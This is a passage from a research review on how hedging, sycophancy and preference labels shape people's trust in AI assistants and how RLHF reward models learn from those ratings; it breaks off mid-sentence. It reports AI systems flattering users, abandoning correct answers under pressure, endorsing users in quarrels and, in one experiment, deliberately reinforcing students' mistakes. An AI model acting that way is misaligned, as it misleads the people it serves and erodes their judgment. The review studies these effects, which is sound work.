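In some experiments, people trusted an AI more when it expressed uncertainty. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites one in which appropriate expressions of uncertainty led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than wording that was too unsure or too confident. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Radensky and colleagues of a music recommender, in which accurate signals of confidence raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance.

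Calibration could explain why these results differ from those of the medical experiment. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges on 20 of the 100. If it hedges at random, as in the medical experiment, about 16 of the hedged answers will be right and four wrong. Someone who checks all 20 will catch about four mistakes, but about 16 of the other 80 answers will be wrong, the same error rate as before. If the hedges instead fall on 14 wrong answers and six right ones, checking all 20 will catch 14 mistakes. Only six of the other 80 answers will be wrong, so the user has more reason to rely on them. Hedges like these make an AI more useful and can earn it warranted trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with its reliability.

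Random hedges helped in the medical experiment because people had been trusting the system far too much, so almost any reason to doubt it helped. If a system were right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to waste time checking correct answers or to reject them. Even in the medical experiment, when the system was right, people who saw impersonal hedges on some answers answered correctly 94.8% of the time without a hedge and 83.1% of the time with one.

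Hedges may lose their effect if they appear too often, as alarms do. If the AI in the example hedged on 90 answers, including all 20 wrong ones, 70 of the hedged answers would be right, and a user who checked them all would save almost no effort compared with checking every answer. Kim and colleagues showed hedges on half the answers in a session of about 20 minutes, and note that people might react differently with repeated use.

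People also may not give an AI credit for refusing to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) varied how often an AI refused and whether it explained its refusals. Participants thought the AI sounded most confident when it gave a genuine answer, less confident when it made one up, and least confident when it refused. They did not think an AI that sometimes refused was more confident in the answers it did give.

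## How do people rate an AI that agrees with them?

An AI's ratings also depend on how it responds to the user's opinions. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to say yes whether a user asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If the woman with the sore back writes that ibuprofen must be fine because she has taken it for years, a sycophantic assistant will tell her she is right.

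Trust rises or falls together with other favourable ratings of the AI in most experiments on sycophancy. Those ratings do not track how accurate or beneficial the AI's responses are.

### One model with four personas

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) wrote instructions giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini three different personas, and compared each with the same model without instructions. They told the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave it a real reason to change. They told the mildly sycophantic persona to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently. They told the strongly sycophantic persona to agree even if it had doubts, and never to say that the user was wrong.

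All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on questions that didn't include a user's opinion, so the instructions had barely affected the model's general knowledge. The researchers then used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and repeatedly challenged the model's answers while playing a user who believed something else. They also gave each version pairs of stories that told the same quarrel from opposite sides. The last two rows of the table come from their experiments with people.

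| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Told both sides of a quarrel they were not in the wrong | 19.4% | 24.6% | 40.7% | 62.7% |
| Discussions that left people less confident in their opinion | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average improvement in an email's score (0–5) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

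The accuracy gap depends heavily on how strongly the user challenges the answer. In a gentler test, where the user only questioned a correct answer, the objective persona wrongly changed it 4.2% of the time and the strongly sycophantic persona 15.4%.

In the first experiment with people, 200 Americans each discussed three proposals (stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics) with one of the personas. They rated the objective persona lower than the default model on trust (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41). They also felt that it treated their views with less respect. Trust and satisfaction therefore differed in the same direction, but the questionnaire did not measure whether people found the AI useful.

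Naveed and Fain found that instructions that helped the model keep its correct answers under pressure also made it less popular in a debate. The proposals have no correct answer, and accuracy was measured on separate tests that the participants never saw, so these people were not choosing wrong answers over right ones.

Neither sycophantic persona scored reliably higher than the default model on trust, satisfaction or respect, although the strongly sycophantic one gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. This may be because the default model already agreed with people so often. On one set of two-choice survey questions, its answer matched the user's stated view 72% of the time, while a model that ignored that view would match it about half the time. When users said they liked a piece of work, the default model's feedback became more positive about as often as the sycophantic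 personas' did.

In the second experiment, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop about the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one persona. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with seven for the mildly sycophantic one. But an AI grader that did not know which persona had helped found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails.

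The task may have been too easy to show a difference, since 64% of these participants described their English writing as advanced. Naveed and Fain also report ratings only for the policy discussions, so their results can't show whether the people who got the most help with an email liked their assistant best.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. The researchers measured ratings and a possible harm in the same people. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had voted that the person telling the story was in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with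 the voters. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing AI compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, human or AI label (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
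|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When the AI agreed with participants, they rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to rely on it, but they became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In their messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the AI, compared with 50% after an endorsing one.

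It is harder to tell whether people were worse off in the live chats, because no outsider had judged who was to blame in the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have owed no apology. Cheng and colleagues also asked what people were willing to do, but did not check whether they later made up with the other person.

In the experiment with labels, half the participants believed that a person had written their reply, although every reply came from an AI. They rated the writer 1.09 points higher on integrity and 0.56 points higher on ability than the other participants did. But the label made no reliable difference to how far an endorsing reply changed participants' views of the quarrel, so trusting the AI less did not protect people from its flattery.

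### Compared with which humans?

Cheng and colleagues also tested how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done. In about 3,000 requests for advice, humans had endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The researchers report that the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would make it about 87%. For 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, the models endorsed the poster 51% of the time, compared with 0% for humans.

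The figure is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where voters had found the poster in the wrong. Reddit users may also be harsher than a friend or colleague would be, since strangers go there to argue. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the forum has its own norms, but report that their findings held when online workers made the judgments instead. In a matched comparison by Maier and colleagues, 87% of AI advisers and 47% of human advisers affirmed the user. That gap is still large, although the human advisers affirmed people far more often than voters did in the Reddit sample.

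The choice of baseline matters less for the ratings, which compare two kinds of AI reply to the same quarrel. It does affect whether we can say that participants who read an endorsing reply were mistaken. If the voters were too harsh on one of the four people in the stories, a participant who felt in the right after reading such a reply may have been partly right.

### Liking agreement or disliking disapproval

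Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply to compare with the other two. They tried writing neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The ratings of the other two could therefore differ because people liked the endorsement, because they disliked being told off, or both.

Naveed and Fain's results suggest that people dislike being challenged, since they gave lower ratings to the persona most likely to challenge them but no higher ratings to the ones that agreed most. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found something similar in a much larger experiment that also measured perceived usefulness. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill or dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

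The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the way the person was leaning. In a version instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, the share was 77%. People found this version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on the rating scale, and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.03. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although that difference could be chance. These effects are tiny, but they would have gone in the opposite direction if people strongly wanted more flattery.

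The more sycophantic chatbot also had less influence on people's decisions. Among people who initially leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the ordinary chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. This effect nearly disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot. On questions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate than those who had no chatbot. Its one-sided arguments evidently still contained useful facts and objections.

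Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly expected a sycophantic chatbot to drive people's choices further apart. It may not have done so because regular users know that these systems tend to agree with them and discount the agreement. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposing choices more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

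The tasks may also explain why people liked agreement so little here and so much in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Someone working out a tax bill mainly wants the right number, while someone who has just described a fight with a friend has their opinion of themselves at stake.

### Help that people did not miss

People can get much less help from an assistant without rating it any lower. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each program sorted cases into two groups, such as high and low earners, and contained four planted errors. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other.

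Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to whichever chatbot the student was using. The agreeable chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs anyway. The corrective one had no such instructions and tended to point out the mistakes.

The researchers scored each repaired program from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (all four errors fixed). Students averaged 49% with the corrective chatbot. With the agreeable one, they averaged 5%, which was not reliably better than leaving the program alone.

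Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They relied on both to about the same extent, but they followed bad advice in 47% of their interactions with the agreeable chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. When asked to compare the two, half noticed no difference. Another five students noticed only something unrelated, such as the formatting, so 71% in all missed the sycophancy.

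The students had some idea of how they had done. They thought their programs had improved more with the corrective chatbot, and said it had offered more alternative ideas. But several blamed themselves for the difference, including one who thought they had done worse with the agreeable chatbot because they had asked irrelevant or uninformed questions. When users blame a failure on their own lack of skill, it won't show up in their rating of the chatbot.

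A correct answer could even lower a student's trust in the chatbot. One student was sure that a program was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere). The corrective chatbot rightly said that it was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot's reliability low because it had been "wrong".

The study had only 24 students, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings. Their scores also varied widely with both chatbots. The corrective chatbot had seen hints drawn from the solutions, which an ordinary assistant would not usually have, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about normal use. Students who often used AI were less affected by the sycophancy, which fits the idea that regular users learn to discount it.

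### Why agreement can look like fairness

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots built on four language models. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

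Seeing an AI as unbiased is close to trusting its integrity. Sycophancy undermines that integrity, so people who saw a sycophantic AI as unbiased seem to have misjudged it. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues made much the same mistake when they called AIs that endorsed them "objective", "fair" or "honest". PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that talking to a sycophantic chatbot also led people to think more highly of their own qualities.

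Even people without vanity have some reason to rate an adviser higher for agreeing with them, because agreement can be evidence that the adviser is accurate. Suppose a man is 80% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question and asks an adviser. He thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. A good adviser will agree with him 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a useless one 50% of the time. The chance that he has found a good adviser therefore rises from 50% to about 60% if the adviser agrees with him, and falls to about 34% if the adviser disagrees.

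The man is reasoning correctly, but if his first belief was wrong, he will give a lower rating to the adviser who could have corrected him. The student did roughly this with the advice about overfitting. The man also assumes that the adviser formed an opinion independently. If the adviser would have agreed with anything, the man learns nothing from the agreement, and his opinion of the adviser should not change. People can correct for this only if they suspect sycophancy, and most of the students in the programming experiment did not.

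How much a chatbot agrees with people seems to affect their political opinions only when the chatbot is unusually one-sided. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in the study by Rathje and colleagues did not shift attitudes, while those explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did. Naveed and Fain likewise found that people changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no reliable difference between personas. People were more likely to lose confidence after talking to the objective persona than to the default model, though that result weakened when the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

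### When agreement lowers trust

Agreement can damage trust when it is visibly wrong. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment with 100 people in which one group used a model that agreed with users' factual errors. This group relied on the model only 58% of the time over three parts of a task, and trusted it less at the end than at the start. Trust rose in the group without the sycophantic model. A factual error can be easier to catch than one-sided advice about a quarrel, where the user may be the only source of information about what happened.

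People can also distrust an AI that seems too eager to please. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divided sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning on the user) and excitement. Trust had almost no correlation with how uncritically an AI seemed to agree. It was lower when people found the AI more obsequious, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34, and higher when they found it more excited, at about 0.25. These effects largely cancelled out in a combined sycophancy score, which had correlations with trust of about −0.1. The correlations can't show whether fawning caused the distrust, since people who already distrusted an AI may have been quicker to find it obsequious.

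Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested praise and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Every version opened with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Two versions then supported that opinion, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one version praised the user and the other stayed neutral and professional.

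Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, such as whether it was pretending just to please its users. The averages below are out of 7.

| | Took the user's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the user's side made the chatbot seem less genuine if it also offered praise, and more genuine if it did not. Praise perhaps led users to question why the chatbot had come round to their opinion. Without praise, they may have thought that their arguments had convinced it. Agreement without praise is therefore riskier, because it increases trust without giving people a warning.

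The evidence that praise and agreement affect trust is indirect. Sun and Wang found that people who thought the chatbot authentic also tended to trust it more, and used that link to estimate how much praise and agreement would change trust. Other effects were not all in the same direction. Praise made the chatbot feel more like a person, which was associated with higher trust, and agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. Participants rated the praising versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81).

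### Is it the disagreement or the way an AI expresses it?

An AI that disagrees often sounds colder than one that agrees, so people might rate it low because of its tone rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain could not rule this out. They instructed the objective persona to correct people directly, keep its answers short, skip unnecessary praise and admit doubt with phrases such as "I am not certain, but". They instructed the sycophantic personas to be warm and avoid expressing uncertainty. Kim and colleagues found in their medical experiment that first-person hedges made people less willing to rely on an AI, so the hedges on their own may have lowered the objective persona's ratings somewhat.

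The ratings give some support to the idea that manner mattered. After adjustment, the objective persona scored 0.78 points lower than the default model on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction, and 0.52 lower on trust. People may have disliked how it spoke more than they doubted what it said. But some people feel disrespected whenever anyone rejects their opinion, however politely, so a low respect score doesn't prove that the tone was at fault.

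In an experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues wrote endorsing and disapproving replies in two styles, one warm and human-like and the other neutral and machine-like. People rated the endorsing replies higher in quality. Style had no reliable effect on that rating, on whether people felt in the right, or on whether they wanted to repair the relationship, so tone can't be the whole explanation for the higher ratings.

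Endorsement appeared to raise trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was neutral, but hardly at all when it was warm. The result only just reached statistical significance, but it matches Sun and Wang's finding that agreement seems less sincere when it is friendly.

In the programming experiment by Bo and colleagues, by contrast, students rated a chatbot that corrected them about as helpful, reliable and enjoyable as one that agreed with them. The researchers designed the chatbots to differ in agreement but to be otherwise similar, and the corrective one could open with encouragement before raising a mistake. This suggests that people will accept a friendly correction, at least about computer code. They may be less willing to accept being told that they treated a friend badly, even in a kind tone.

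Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that validated people but still gave them both sides might therefore be enjoyable without making them overconfident. The students interviewed by Bo and colleagues disagreed about whether they wanted this warmth. Two said a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions, while another had learned to be suspicious of agreeable answers and would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

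Research on warmth in general is just as mixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites two studies. In one, by Xiao and colleagues, warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. In the other, by Takayanagi and colleagues, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, although its guidance was worse.

None of these experiments fully separates harsh disagreement from tactful disagreement. The warm replies in the study by Cheng and colleagues were informal and emotional, but such replies can still be blunt. Naveed and Fain's mildly sycophantic persona raised its concerns gently, but it also had instructions to move towards the user's position if the user pushed back. A fairer test would use a persona that is just as gentle but, like the objective persona, keeps its answer when it is correct. The same people would then rate the conversation and use the advice.

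## What do preference labels measure?

People's ratings matter beyond a single conversation because developers use them to train AI assistants. Developers usually record a rating as a preference label, which shows that a rater preferred one answer to another but not why. A rater who picks "yes, that's fine" over the cautious answer about ibuprofen may have found it more useful, trusted it more, or liked that it was short, and the label would be the same in each case.

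### From labels to a trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers. It then has three stages:

1. The model writes two or more answers to each of many questions, and raters choose the ones they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts which answers raters would choose.
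3. Developers adjust the first model so that it produces answers with high scores.

In the last stage, the reward model replaces the raters because people could not read every answer the first model produces.

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

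Here σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose a rater preferred A to B. If the model scored A one point higher than B, it already gave that choice a 73% chance, so training widens the gap only a little. If it scored A one point lower, the chance was 27%, and the correction is nearly three times as strong.

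Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A label therefore can't show that the preferred answer was good. For example, if two answers about ibuprofen are both wrong, one is still labeled as preferred.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, write the usual goal of the last stage as:

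average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities for its answers have changed. If the probability of an answer has risen from 10% to 40%, the penalty each time the model gives that answer is β × ln 4, or about 0.14 points if β is 0.1. The penalty helps the model keep what it learned earlier and discourages answers that score highly without being good.

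Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) notes that these methods make the same assumptions about how people form preferences.

### Why a choice doesn't reveal the reason

Suppose a rater gives the confident answer about ibuprofen 6 out of 7 for usefulness and 4 for trust, and the hedged answer 4 for usefulness and 6 for trust. Suppose also that the rater's overall score is a weighted sum of the two, with a weight of 0.7 on usefulness and 0.3 on trust:

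- **Confident answer:** 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4
- **Hedged answer:** 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.6

The confident answer leads by 0.8 points, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so this rater would choose it 69% of the time. A rater with the weights reversed would choose it 31% of the time.

A single label is weak evidence of whether a rater cares more about usefulness or trust. If the two kinds of rater are equally common, seeing one choose the confident answer raises the chance that they care more about usefulness from 50% to 69%.

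Collecting thousands of labels on the same two answers would not solve the problem. The confident answer is two points ahead on usefulness and two points behind on trust, so its lead is twice the gap between the weights. If raters choose it 69% of the time, the gap is 0.4, which fits weights of 0.7 and 0.3 but also 1.4 and 1.0. The weights need not add up to 1, and larger ones mean that raters choose more consistently. The same 69% would also fit a group in which 69% of people always choose the confident answer and the rest never do.

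Developers could separate these weights by adding a pair of answers that differ only in usefulness. If both answers score 5 for trust, and one scores 6 for usefulness and the other 4, a usefulness weight of 0.7 predicts that raters will choose the more useful one 80% of the time, and a weight of 1.4 predicts 94%. But developers can find such pairs only if they also ask raters to score usefulness and trust separately, and the pairs may be rare because the halo effect makes the two ratings rise and fall together.

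Real answers differ in far more than two ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) compares working out why someone preferred an answer to working out why a student chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the reason was Brown's small classes rather than its earlier place in the alphabet. The standard model treats every such difference as an equally plausible reason.

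In two experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. A computer program inferred from these choices what each person cared about and described it in plain language, and participants could edit the descriptions. Their edits helped the program predict choices it had not seen. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a related method, which asks people about separate features as well as their overall choice. Someone who prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape may also be revealing that weight doesn't matter to them.

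The equivalent for advice would be to ask raters which answer they found more useful, which they trusted more, and which they preferred overall. Developers could then see how raters weigh their impressions of usefulness and trust. To learn whether the advice was right or helped anyone, developers would have to check it or ask people later how things turned out.

### What the instructions ask for

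Developers influence the weights when they tell raters what to look for. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the full rating instructions for a dataset that the chip company Nvidia made for training reward models. About 1,000 people in the United States, hired through a contractor, rated the two answers in each pair one after the other. The final dataset has 21,362 answers, each with scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and length.

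The instructions define helpfulness as "How useful and helpful the response is" and describe it as the overall quality rating. To score a 4, an answer must be "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". No item covers whether the rater trusts the answer or would act on it. The main score is therefore close to perceived usefulness, except that raters judge how useful the answer would be to someone else.

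One of the examples shows how helpfulness can differ from correctness. A user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?" The answer "No" gets 4 for both helpfulness and correctness. The answer "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user asked for a yes or a no.

Several of the rules favour honesty. Raters must mark whether an answer fails to address a false premise in the question, which should count against sycophantic answers. They must also rate an answer that declines a task for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts. If they can't verify key information themselves, they can record that they are unsure whether it is correct.

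In the finished dataset, ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in an earlier version. Knowing one score was therefore enough to predict the other almost exactly. Helpfulness correlated much less with coherence (0.498) and hardly at all with length (0.060). Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness mattered more in the newer dataset because nearly all its answers were coherent, so factual errors became a more important difference between them.

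The correlation doesn't show that the answers people found helpful were true, because the correctness score is also the raters' opinion. That score covers completeness as well as accuracy, so an answer that leaves out something useful loses points for both correctness and helpfulness. The halo effect could also raise the correlation, and so could Nvidia's data selection. Nvidia kept the scores of the three raters who agreed most on each answer and left out about half of all the ratings it had collected. Removing disagreement makes any real link between two scores easier to see.

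Separate scores let developers choose how much each quality counts. Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict all five qualities, then searched for the weights that did best on a standard test. For one model, these were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for length. Someone who thinks correctness has too little weight can see the number and change it. But when two scores agree as closely as helpfulness and correctness did here, moving weight from one to the other will rarely change which answer scores higher.

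### Hired raters and people who need the answer

More than 95% of the questions in HelpSteer2 came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, so the hired raters were judging answers to other people's questions. A rater who reads the two answers about ibuprofen probably doesn't have high blood pressure and won't take the drug. She can notice that an answer is clear and seems to fit the question, but she won't know which blood pressure tablet the woman takes and will never hear what happened to her.

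Hired raters have instructions and are paid to be careful, and at least two people reviewed each HelpSteer2 rating. A user may spend only two seconds on a thumbs-up. But the user knows what she wanted and has a reason to care whether the answer is right. *Relying on the Unreliable* warns that the paid participants in its trivia experiments may have behaved differently from people who use an AI for their own purposes, and the same could be true of hired raters.

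Users don't necessarily rate advice by its results. They can rate it before they know how it turned out, and someone who later finds the advice was wrong may not return to change the rating.

Raters' choices also depend on what they believe the AI can do. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car actually drives poorly, training it on that preference could send it off the cliff. In an experiment, the researchers changed participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the participants' preferences changed too.

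Their theory concerns agents that act, but a similar problem could arise with advice. A rater who assumes the AI is knowledgeable about medicine may prefer the plain "yes", while one who doubts this may prefer the answer that mentions a pharmacist. The two labels would then differ because the raters disagree about the AI's knowledge, even if they care equally about safety.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

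In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what raters favour. They asked one group of online workers to rate the overall quality of AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group to check the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request.

Refusals lowered the quality scores most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of what the user had supplied lowered them much less. Differences in the raters' tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2. Nvidia's raters scored correctness and helpfulness together, after reading instructions about mistakes. Hosking and colleagues let quality raters use whatever criteria they thought important, and had other people look for the errors. Raters may pay more attention to accuracy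 when a form prompts them to think about it.

To study tone, Hosking and colleagues told the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Across these texts, ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of quality. The correlation alone can't show that raters rewarded an assertive tone, since good answers may also sound more assured. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so it changed more than tone.

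The error checks give stronger evidence that tone misleads people. The researchers checked 300 texts for each type of error themselves and compared their results with the workers'. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims to get wrong. This pattern looks like the confidence heuristic, and it means that even a separate question about accuracy may partly measure tone.

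The workers also had trouble telling the error types apart. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes paired a question with the answer to a different question. The workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't change whether its facts are true.

### Agreement and hedges

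According to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 study of sycophancy with the same lead author found that language models tend to give answers that users rate favourably instead of answers that match the truth. In the experiments on quarrels and political opinions, people often gave better ratings to an AI that took their side or didn't challenge them, which helps explain how such ratings arise.

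*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined hedges and expressions of certainty in four datasets used to train a public reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. When one text had a hedge and the other was a plain statement, raters chose the hedged one 9% less often. Phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), and raters chose plain statements a little more often than emphatic ones.

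The difference for hedges is small, and it may not come from the hedges themselves. Writers and models tend to hedge when they have less information, so the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. The comparison also didn't separate justified hedges from unjustified ones.

The reward model trained on these datasets penalized hedges much more than the labels did. When the researchers had it score opening phrases as replies to questions about capital cities, plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedges −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain openings and hedges would mean that raters prefer the plain opening more than 99% of the time, which is far from what the labels show. One reason may be that the researchers scored phrases such as "I think it's" without any answer after them, and a reward model trained on complete answers may handle such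 fragments badly. Still, the test shows that a reward model's scores can differ greatly from the labels it was trained on.

### Different raters want different things

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) later looked for preferences without deciding in advance which ones to test. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they analysed seven datasets with a program that finds recurring differences between the two answers in a pair. A language model then described each difference in words, and the researchers calculated how much it changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. The table shows some of the results on directness and uncertainty.

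| Who gave the labels | What the answer did | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Raters for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset | Expressed uncertainty or deflected the question | −14 |
| Raters for HH-RLHF | Gave direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| Reddit users | Gave a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Participants in PRISM, a study of people's values | Asserted definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
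| Participants in PRISM | Declined to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Raters for Community Alignment, another dataset about values | Said that the answer depended on the person's circumstances | +1 |
| Users of LMArena, a website for comparing AI models | Refused the request | −31 |

People generally preferred answers that engaged with their question, but they didn't always prefer definite ones. PRISM participants disliked when an AI pushed an opinion and when it refused to give one. In Community Alignment, saying "it depends" made almost no difference to which answers people preferred.

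The groups also disagreed about refusals. HH-RLHF raters preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users strongly preferred answers that complied, often with toxic requests. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so the same refusal may be labeled as better in one part of the training data and worse in another. A reward model trained on the mixture learns a compromise that neither group chose.

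The HH-RLHF result is weaker evidence against hedges than it seems, because the category combines uncertainty with deflection. Raters might have disliked answers that change the subject but not answers such as "I'm not sure, but here is how to find out." Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because their method can't detect whether an answer is right. Their results therefore don't show whether raters preferred definite answers that were also more accurate.

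The features that Movva and colleagues found accounted for about two thirds of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset where raters wrote down their reasons, 60% of those reasons matched at least one feature the program had detected in the pair of responses, compared with 33% for features chosen at random from the rest. This suggests the program detected some of what raters had in mind. But these are still correlations, so a feature associated with preferred responses may not be why raters preferred them. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn from the feature either way.

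Source links are another feature that can win approval without improving an answer. *Search Arena* (2025) examined users' choices between answers from AI systems that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, and the association was statistically reliable. They preferred more citations both when the citations supported the claims next to them and when they were irrelevant. Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect.

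Users who had read the sources would presumably give no credit for irrelevant ones, so many users were probably just counting the links or glancing at them. This fits the medical search experiment, where people opened links for only about a third of answers. Answers with more citations may also have been more thorough in other ways, which users could have valued even if they ignored the links.

### Thumbs-up ratings on real conversations

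Most of these datasets come from people comparing two answers. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, studied people's conversations with its assistant, Claude, and the ratings that users gave them. They looked for conversations that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs and decisions, which they call disempowerment potential. It takes three forms:

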